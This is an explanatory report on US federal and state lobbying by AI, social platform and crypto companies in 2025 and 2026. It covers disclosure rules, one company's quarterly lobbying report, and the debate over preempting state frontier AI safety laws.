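# Industry lobbying on AI, social platforms and crypto in the United States, 2025 to 2026

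## How technology companies lobby in Washington and what they must disclose

Lobbying is trying to persuade officials to make, change or drop a law, a rule or a decision. It is legal in the United States, where the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. Federal law regulates it mostly through disclosure, so a company may spend as much as it likes on lobbying if it files reports. Technology companies have lobbied Washington for decades, but since 2025 the makers of AI models, chips, social platforms and crypto products have lobbied on a larger scale than before, often against one another. Spending on all federal lobbying rose 15.9 percent in 2025 to $5.33 billion, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI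 Policy* (2026). *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI.

Figures like these come from reports that lobbyists and their clients file themselves, and the reports cover only part of what companies do to influence policy. Much of the rest goes through groups that do not have to name their donors, or takes place in conversations that the law does not count as lobbying.

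### The companies

Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by revenue and the amount of computing used in training. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Nvidia and AMD design the chips that AI companies use to train their models, and want to sell those chips abroad too. Both lobbied on changes to export control rules in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

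The social platforms include Meta's Facebook and Instagram, Google's YouTube, TikTok, Snap and X. Meta and Google also develop AI, and they lobby on both subjects. In that same quarter, Axios found, both companies lobbied on children's online safety bills, copyright, chips and AI training for workers. In crypto, Coinbase runs the largest US exchange, and Ripple sells payment services built around a token called XRP. Circle and Tether issue stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in both AI and crypto and lobbies in its own name. It was already doing so in the third quarter of 2024, when it spent $450,000, slightly more than OpenAI's $430,000, according to Axios (2024).

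### What the law counts as lobbying

Congress passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act in 1995 and amended it in 2007 to require additional and more frequent disclosures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House collect the filings and publish guidance on them. Only the US Attorney for the District of Columbia can enforce the Act.

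The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a *lobbying contact* as any spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about federal legislation, rules, programs, contracts or nominations. *Lobbying activities* are those contacts plus the work behind them, such as planning, research and background papers. A *lobbyist* is someone a client pays who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period.

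A company with a lobbyist on staff must register if it expects its lobbying expenses to exceed $16,000 in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Both have 45 days to register and must then file a lobbying report every quarter. Registrants and their lobbyists must also report their political contributions twice a year.

A person must meet all the tests to count as a lobbyist, so a firm whose staff divide the work may not have to register. The Secretary and the Clerk give the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One meets officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but never talks to an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much the client pays.

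A communication must also be with a covered official to count as a lobbying contact. Covered officials include every member of Congress and their staff, the president and vice-president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, senior political appointees, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants, even very senior ones, are not covered. So a chip maker's engineer could spend a month explaining a draft export rule to the career staff writing it without making a lobbying contact. The Act also excludes communications that a federal contract requires, which benefits AI companies that already sell to the government, but it does count pitches for new contracts.

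### Four hard cases

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has dinner with the president and argues against a bill. Such meals do happen. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), pictures Donald Trump among business leaders at a "Super Intelligence (AI) luncheon". The president is a covered official, so the argument is a lobbying contact. But the chief executive is almost certainly not a lobbyist, because hardly anyone who runs a large company spends a fifth of their time lobbying. If the company has registered because of its other staff, it must include some of the cost of preparing for the dinner in its quarterly total. It does not have to disclose the chief executive's name or the dinner, since the report covers only the bodies that the company's lobbyists contacted.

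The public knew about one round of OpenAI's meetings in Washington because the company confirmed them. After Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 on voluntary government testing of new AI models, an OpenAI spokesperson said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, would meet administration officials and lawmakers of both parties, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence.

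A television advertisement that urges viewers to call their senators about a bill is "grassroots" lobbying, which the Act does not cover. But a company may choose to report its spending under the tax code's definitions of lobbying, which include grassroots and state-level work, and if it does, it may not subtract that spending from its total. Two companies could therefore run identical campaigns and report quite different totals. Anyone comparing firms by their filings should probably check which accounting method each one used, which few press accounts mention.

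Whether a company must count a grant to a think tank as lobbying spending depends on the intent behind it. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House treat research as a lobbying activity if it is "intended, at the time of its preparation, for use in contacts". A company's reported total should therefore include a study it commissions for its lobbyists to hand to senators, but not general support for a think tank that agrees with it. Outsiders have no good way to tell the two apart. If the think tank itself lobbies, it has to name a funder only when the funder both gives more than $5,000 in a quarter toward that lobbying and takes an active part in planning or supervising it, which means doing more than donating.

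The federal Act does not cover lobbying of state governments. This is a large omission for AI, because states have written many of the rules. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) describes the growth of OpenAI's policy staff alongside bipartisan efforts across the country to regulate the technology. Each state has its own disclosure law, and some require disclosures that federal law does not. In January 2026, for instance, OpenAI (2026) filed a statement with California's Secretary of State about the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The group's registered name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI", and the company also had to disclose who owns the subsidiary that signed the form, a chain of ownership that leads to Microsoft.

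### The channels

Companies lobby most directly through their own staff. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet had 88 and Meta 86. The younger companies recruit from the older ones. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google.

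Companies also hire outside lobbying firms, often for their partners' connections. The Revolving Door Project noted that OpenAI has paid Miller Strategies, the firm of Republican fundraiser Jeff Miller. KDCR Partners, a Washington firm, registered to lobby for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government found that newer firms were benefiting from AI, including one run by a former Google antitrust counsel and another led by a retired Virginia congressman. Registrants must disclose some of this background by listing any covered government post that each lobbyist held in the previous 20 years.

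An outside lobbying firm reports its fee as income, and the client is supposed to include the same fee in its own expenses, so adding the two counts the money twice. For 2025, firms reported $2.81 billion in income and organisations lobbying for themselves reported $3.34 billion in expenses. LegiList uses the larger figure for each organisation, so its total is $5.33 billion rather than $6.16 billion.

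A trade association lobbies on behalf of its members, who fund it through dues. TechNet, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represent technology companies, and the Blockchain Association represents crypto firms. Chamber of Progress has counted OpenAI and Apple among its partner companies. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who has lobbied on technology has "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist". Associations file lobbying reports, but these don't show which member wanted what, so a company can use an association to advance a position it would rather not defend under its own name. The reports don't name a company that only pays dues and attends general meetings. The association must name a member that helps to choose the lobbyists or set the priorities and pays more than $5,000 a quarter toward the work, unless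 the association's website already lists that member. This exemption doesn't apply if the member controls a substantial part of the lobbying, which the Secretary and the Clerk put at about 20 percent.

Supporter groups present themselves as movements of users, parents or small businesses. Coinbase launched Stand With Crypto in 2023 to organise crypto owners as voters, and OpenAI's coalition in California is another example. The law has no separate category for these groups, so what the public can see about one depends on the legal form its founders choose, often an advocacy nonprofit.

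Advocacy nonprofits are called 501(c)(4) organisations, after the paragraph of the tax code that exempts them from income tax. Companies and individuals may give them any amount. They may lobby without limit for their cause, and they may spend on elections as long as politics is not their primary activity. They do not have to name their donors publicly. Anthropic's $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, became public because the company announced it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) compared the gift with the $125 million that Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation, planned to spend that year.

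A company may not give its own money to a federal candidate, but it can set up an ordinary political action committee, or PAC, which collects voluntary contributions from employees and gives limited amounts to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that Anthropic formed one, AnthroPAC, in April 2026, and that each employee may contribute up to $5,000 a year. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including corporate money, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Federal contractors and foreign companies may not contribute to one. Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but when a donor is an advocacy nonprofit, the filing usually doesn't show who funded the nonprofit.

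At least three new super PACs with money from major technology companies launched between July and September 2025, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns for limits on money in politics. The companies' lobbying totals do not include any of that money.

### One lobbying report, line by line

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 is a fairly typical example, though more complete than many. It opens with an address, 548 Market Street in San Francisco, and an ID number ending in 59201, which is Anthropic's client number in the public database. Anthony Cimino signed the report at 8:52 p.m. on July 20, the day the reports were due.

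A company that lobbies for itself reports its expenses on line 13, as a "good faith estimate" rounded to the nearest $10,000. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) put Anthropic's figure at nearly $2 million. Line 14 shows the accounting method, which determines whether the total includes advertising and state-level work. The company gives no other financial detail, so readers can't tell how much of the $2 million went on any particular bill, and they can learn how much went to outside firms only from those firms' own reports.

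The body of the report repeats a five-line block, lines 15 to 19, for each issue area. Anthropic reported seven areas: computers, science, defense, health care, consumer safety, energy and labor. Line 16 of each block lists the "specific lobbying issues". Under computers, the company listed nine general matters, including AI in health care, military procurement, and "distillation", the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. It also listed the federal budget, a Commerce Department rule on chip exports, and 14 bills. The bills include the KIDS Act and the GUARD Act, which concern children's use of chatbots, as well as the Chip Security Act and the annual defense bill.

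The Act requires filings to give bill numbers as far as practicable, and a reader who follows them over several quarters can see when a company starts lobbying on an issue. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, used third-quarter filings to report that AI companies had taken up competition law. But companies differ in how much detail they volunteer. OpenAI's entry in the computer section of its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 was a single line listing artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and copyright.

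Line 17 lists the bodies contacted. Anthropic named the House, the Senate, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It did not give officials' names, dates or the number of meetings, because the form has no place for them. Anthropic also listed military procurement as an issue and filled in a block on defense, but did not list the Defense Department among the bodies contacted. The form would look the same whether its lobbyists raised the subject only with other bodies, or the company spoke to the department through people who are not lobbyists, with officials whom the Act does not cover, or in conversations that a contract required.

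Line 18 lists the lobbyists' names. The computer, science and defense blocks list seven, and the block about children's safety lists two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is not on any of them. The remaining lines cover foreign owners and lobbyists' criminal convictions.

The report's most important omission is which side the client took. Next to the bills, Anthropic wrote "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence" or "matters related to export controls", which is all the law requires. One of the 14 bills is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter controls on chip exports and Nvidia for looser ones, but if both lobbied on that bill, they could write exactly the same words on line 16.

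Axios reported that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, which took the company's models offline and set off a rush to negotiate. When Anthropic listed "export controls" in its lobbying disclosure for that quarter, it may have meant controls on Nvidia's chips, on its own models, or both.

Lobbying reports don't show which side a company took, and this matters most when people add up the totals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, by POGO's reckoning. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the group that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is too strong, because the same article notes that some companies favour more oversight, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports regulation.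 He may well be right about most of the money, but the lobbying reports cannot settle it. The older companies' totals also cover everything from digital taxes to content moderation, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) pointed out, so Meta's total does not measure its spending on AI.

### Sixty votes and must-pass bills

Senate rules make a bill much easier to block than to pass, and this shapes what technology lobbyists try to do. Ending debate on a bill over a minority's objection takes 60 of the 100 votes. Republicans began 2025 with 53 seats, so nearly any bill on AI, platforms or crypto needed at least seven senators from the other side, while a company that wanted to stop one needed only 41 senators to oppose ending debate. Most technology bills never reach a vote. Budget bills can pass by a simple majority under a special procedure, but its rules exclude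 most provisions that are not about taxes or spending.

When a measure could not get 60 Senate votes on its own, members of Congress try to attach it to a bill that has to pass. Congress has enacted a defense authorization bill every year for more than six decades, and it must also fund the government. A senator who dislikes an addition to the defense bill would have to vote against the whole bill to stop it. Committee leaders settle much of the final text in private, late in the year, and companies lobby as hard to keep provisions out as to get them in. Axios found that AI companies were already lobbying in the autumn of 2024 on AI bills that might be attached to year-end legislation. The chance of such additions is probably also why Anthropic's list includes the defense bill for fiscal 2027, next to an entry for export controls.

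## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

Bills are easy to block in the Senate, which usually helps technology companies but hurts them on state AI laws. States have already passed these laws, so companies that dislike them need Congress to pass a bill, which their opponents only have to block. Since May 2025, the White House, AI developers and their investors have tried several times to get a federal law that overrides the state ones. Congress had not passed one as of early December 2026.

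*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme, so when Congress legislates under one of its powers, such as its power over interstate commerce, it can cancel state laws on the same subject. People who say they favour preemption can mean different things. A *moratorium* stops states from enforcing their laws without putting a federal rule in their place. A *replacement standard*, often called a "ceiling" in Washington, sets a federal rule and cancels state rules on the same subject, including stricter ones. A *federal minimum*, often called a "floor", applies everywhere but lets any state demand more.

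California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident with a frontier model, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under a moratorium on state laws, developers would have no deadline anywhere. A replacement standard of 15 days would give Texas a rule it lacks now, but would override the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. A federal minimum of 15 days would also cover Texas, but would leave the 72-hour deadlines in place. Companies that operate nationwide would still have to meet those deadlines, so a federal minimum would do little for companies that object to the strictest state's law.

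Much of the bargaining in 2026 was also over the scope of the override. It might cover every state law that mentions AI, only laws on how companies build models, or only laws on catastrophic risk.

### Two failures in 2025

House Republicans first tried to override state AI laws in May 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing nearly any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants so that it would fit the Senate's rules for budget bills. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices.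 She withdrew from the deal within about a day.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was less complete than that margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. By September he had vowed to revive the ten-year version, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. He had also published a plan that Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) described as a "light-touch" approach that could preempt state rules. Still, many Republicans did oppose the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it, and Republican governors had objected to losing laws they had signed.

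Republicans made a second attempt in November, circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to attach the language to the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly backed the idea. Republican leaders dropped it in early December for lack of support, so neither chamber took a recorded vote on it.

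### The December 2025 executive order

Trump then tried to act without Congress. A president can't repeal a state law, so the executive order he signed on December 11, 2025 works through federal agencies. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considers onerous and to withhold some broadband money from states that have them. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state rules under statutes they already administer.

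Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, separately opposed the FCC's efforts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since that December. It contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to the headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the order, since an agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress. But the order could still lead states to pass weaker laws if they expect a federal lawsuit or the loss of a grant.

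The order also told Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and David Sacks, then his AI adviser, to draft a proposal for Congress. The White House published the three-page framework on March 20, 2026. It "does not change the law", according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). The framework would stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A speaker in a discussion published by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) called it very broad preemption "combined with very little in the way of federal policy". That makes it closer to a moratorium than to a replacement standard.

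Blackburn circulated a different draft that spring, the Trump America AI Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the bill would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and would preempt certain state rules, but it would expressly let states adopt stronger protections. The law firm pointed out that this left a lot of room for state law, although the bill's stated goal was a single federal rulebook.

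### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first detailed offer to trade preemption for federal duties. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, had two more sponsors from each party. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically" regulates the development of an AI model. States would have kept their general laws and any law on how people sell, deploy or use AI.

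In return, developers of frontier models would have taken on federal duties much like those that California, New York and Illinois had already legislated. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They would also have had to hire a licensed private auditor within a year of enactment and again every six months. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and judged whether the company complied with the law and whether its precautions were adequate to the risk. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. State attorneys general would have shared enforcement with the federal government.

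The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, would have licensed the auditors. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Trahan's staff wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and "preempt" two other California laws, one that requires summaries of training data and one on watermarks, part of which would have survived. Roll Call noted that the draft itself did not make this distinction. The effect for states is the same, because their own law stops applying in both cases.

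The hardest question about the draft was where development ends and deployment begins. A state law forbidding companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm would probably survive, because it regulates what a company offers to the public. If the law also required the developer to test for this behaviour before release, or to train it out of the model, a court could well treat those requirements as regulation of development. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to affect frontier safety laws most but warned that many state laws combine development and deployment duties.

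Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for regulation into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun advertising against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did not do enough to justify overriding the states. Labor unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft, and House Democrats did so within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The headline overstates the freeze, since the draft preserved general consumer law. The White House, by contrast, had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's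 inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, said in a commentary that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI to date, but that Congress should not pass it. The institute thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

### The narrower FRONTIER Act

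On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which rewrote the draft's main safety provisions after seven weeks of comments. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the deployment and use of AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The summary describes the barred obligations as "new", but it also says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, which all predate the bill. Unless Congress clarified the clause, courts would have to decide whether it covers those laws.

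Several earlier critics supported the new bill. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because its override reached too far, but endorsed the new bill, according to a press release collected by Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in a set of endorsements that Trahan's office published as *What They're Saying*. A congresswoman's office will choose favorable comments, but even these include reservations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, asked Congress not to preempt any state law until the federal replacement was ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a whistleblower channel.

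These groups changed position mostly because of the scope of the override. The FRONTIER Act would still replace state standards with a federal one and stop states from going further on catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a Senate bill. They discussed combining an override of state laws with a duty of care for the most capable models and a federal power to block unsafe ones. They had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) cites sources who said this was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz was now discussing much more federal regulation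 alongside preemption than a year earlier, when he had wanted ten years with no state rules and little in their place.

### What each company asks for

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In March 2025 it suggested to the White House that developers who voluntarily worked with the federal government get relief from state AI laws. By June 2026 it wanted mandatory rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asked Congress to adopt the core requirements shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws, add federal testing before release, and then preempt state laws that address the same frontier risks. States would still regulate subjects such as youth protection and electricity. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" because the states write the rules first and Congress copies them.

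In July, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that if Congress does nothing, states can create a national standard in practice by passing laws that mirror one another. He called the Obernolte-Trahan work "a productive step forward". OpenAI thus backs a federal standard that would replace state laws, is fairly narrow in scope and imposes real duties. Its president, Greg Brockman, has personally funded Leading the Future, the super PAC that favours lighter regulation. His money has helped pay for a campaign that fits OpenAI's position of early 2025 better than its current one.

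Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued instead for a federal transparency standard, and said that states could meanwhile pass narrow disclosure rules that the standard would later override, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. A year later, the company told Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on "catastrophic AI risks" that includes independent safety tests, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal* (2026). It also thinks that only the federal government should be able to block the release of a model.

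Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It already publishes much of what Amodei wanted the law to require, so such a law would cost it less than it would cost a rival that publishes little. OpenAI is in a similar position with the three state laws it wants Congress to copy. This helps explain why the largest developers can accept such rules, though it doesn't make either proposal a bad one.

In its March 2025 comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, Google asked the federal government to preempt state rules on frontier models. That June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium on state AI laws. Microsoft's public position was less clear, because its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said the same month that talk of no regulation would hold the field back. Meta has tried to influence state legislators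 as well as Congress. It complained of inconsistent state rules when it launched a super PAC for state elections in September 2025.

Andreessen Horowitz has been the most persistent advocate of preemption among investors. It wants the law to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave model development mostly alone. In a December 2025 roadmap for Congress, the firm proposed that federal law govern model development, including a national disclosure standard for developers, and that states keep the power to punish harmful uses within their borders. This is also a replacement standard, but its federal duties are much lighter than those either OpenAI or Anthropic now accepts.

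Trade associations have split over how much state law Congress should preempt. NetChoice supported the 2025 moratorium. BSA (2026), the business software association, to which Microsoft belongs, suggested a more modest principle in January 2026, that when Congress sets a national approach to a specific AI issue, that approach should preempt state laws on the same issue. By implication, states could still regulate any issue on which Congress has not acted. A week later, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a group of organisations asked Congress to preempt certain state laws temporarily "while a durable national framework is developed". Under the coalition's approach, companies would get relief before Congress had agreed on a national framework, and would have less reason to help it agree.

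### Do state laws conflict, and what do they cost?

The case for preemption has several steps, which the companies seldom set out separately. The first steps are that state AI laws conflict with one another, that complying with all of them is expensive, and that the expense falls hardest on startups. The remaining steps are that AI is an interstate business and therefore a matter for Congress, and that Congress will regulate AI properly if it takes over from the states.

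State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted around a hundred measures enacted. The number of bills is a poor guide to what companies have to do, because most never pass and many that do pass cover matters such as a state's own use of AI.

Laws can also differ without conflicting. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours satisfies New York, Illinois and California together. Laws truly conflict only when one state requires what another forbids, and the three frontier laws are unlikely to do that. OpenAI describes them as harmonised and as showing "a meaningful consensus", which weakens its warnings about a patchwork of state laws. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that states still disagree on key definitions and on scope. If two states define an "incident"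 differently, a company's lawyers have to check each event against both definitions, even if the answer is usually the same. Future laws in other states may also be less consistent than these three.

Very little of the evidence on the cost of differing state laws is about AI. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues from experience with other digital technologies that a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The best-known estimate concerns privacy. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, projected that if all 50 states passed different privacy laws, the laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Privacy laws apply to any firm with enough customer data, whereas frontier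 AI laws apply to a handful of developers, most of which already publish safety plans. For those developers, the extra cost of the state laws is probably small compared with what they spend on training models, although nobody seems to have measured it. Laws on AI in hiring or lending apply to many more businesses and may well cost more in total.

### "Little Tech"

Andreessen Horowitz popularised the term "Little Tech" in 2024 for startups that it argued were losing out to larger companies in Washington. The argument has some economic basis, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company has to read the law, hire a lawyer and write the documents whether it has ten employees or ten thousand. In 2019, economists working for California's Department of Justice estimated the initial cost of the state's privacy act at $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for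 one with more than 500. That works out to $5,000 per employee at a firm of ten and $200 at a firm of 10,000. If AI laws work the same way, they give big companies an advantage over small ones.

Legislators know this, so they set thresholds. The state frontier laws apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which few startups could afford, and reserve the heaviest duties for those that also have large revenues. The FRONTIER Act would go further. Its auditing duties start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and only a company with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would need continuous outside verification. Lehane also invokes startups when he warns against a patchwork, but the laws he discusses there mostly bind OpenAI and its largest competitors.

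The argument is stronger against California's training data law, which has no size threshold and so covers startups and open-source developers. Trahan's office gave this reason for preempting it. But most AI startups build products on other companies' models, and the laws that trouble them are more likely to be about chatbots, hiring or health care. Both Obernolte-Trahan bills would leave most of those laws in force. The kind of preemption that can attract Democratic votes would therefore mostly help the largest developers. Congress would have to override state laws on the use of AI to help Little Tech much, and that broader kind of preemption failed in 2025.

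### Interstate commerce

The White House framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. The interstate claim is hard to dispute, because a model trained in one state serves users in all of them and no developer is going to build fifty versions. One large state can thus set the rule for the country, though voters in other states, such as Utah, have no say in its choices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law a year after it passed, makes the related point that the state's choices in implementing the law matter across the United States and abroad.

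This establishes that Congress may preempt state AI laws, which few lawyers doubt, but not that states must refrain from regulating AI until Congress does so. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from farms in other states. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, has argued that the Constitution protects substantial state authority over AI, according to Law360's *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework*.

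A pure moratorium is legally vulnerable under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports-betting case in which the Supreme Court held that Congress may regulate private parties but may not simply order states not to legislate. Supporters could reply, perhaps successfully, that a moratorium gives companies a federal right to operate free of state rules, like the one Congress gave airlines when it deregulated them in 1978. A replacement standard avoids the problem because it plainly regulates the companies.

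### Will Congress act?

The last step matters most, because a company that gets preemption first has little reason to want the federal rules afterwards. Carson replies that for two decades state lawmakers have been the backstop on technology while Congress stalled. Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law, for instance, though many states have. Unions have a similar worry. The Teamsters want states to require human drivers in heavy autonomous trucks. They opposed the 2025 moratorium because it could have voided such laws while Congress offered truck drivers nothing in return.

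Trahan's office has argued that an expiry date solves this because Congress has to return to the subject when preemption lapses after three years. But in 1998 Congress banned state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Two of the June draft's three sections modelled on the state frontier laws would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress had later renewed only the preemption, the replacement standard would have become something close to a moratorium.

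At least one AI safety advocate opposes holding out for perfect terms. In Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI warned Congress not to let the dispute over preemption derail a federal law that the country needs regardless. State laws can't direct federal agencies or let them use classified intelligence to test models. Blocking a federal bill over its preemption clause also blocks these measures, which is a real drawback of the states' position.

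### The November proposal and the new Congress

On November 19, 2026, House members Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and accept outside checks. It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors had not finished the text and were still asking for comments.

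This form is the least attractive to the companies because they would take on federal duties and keep every state duty they have now. It could still help them a little, since states that are satisfied with the federal rule may not write their own.

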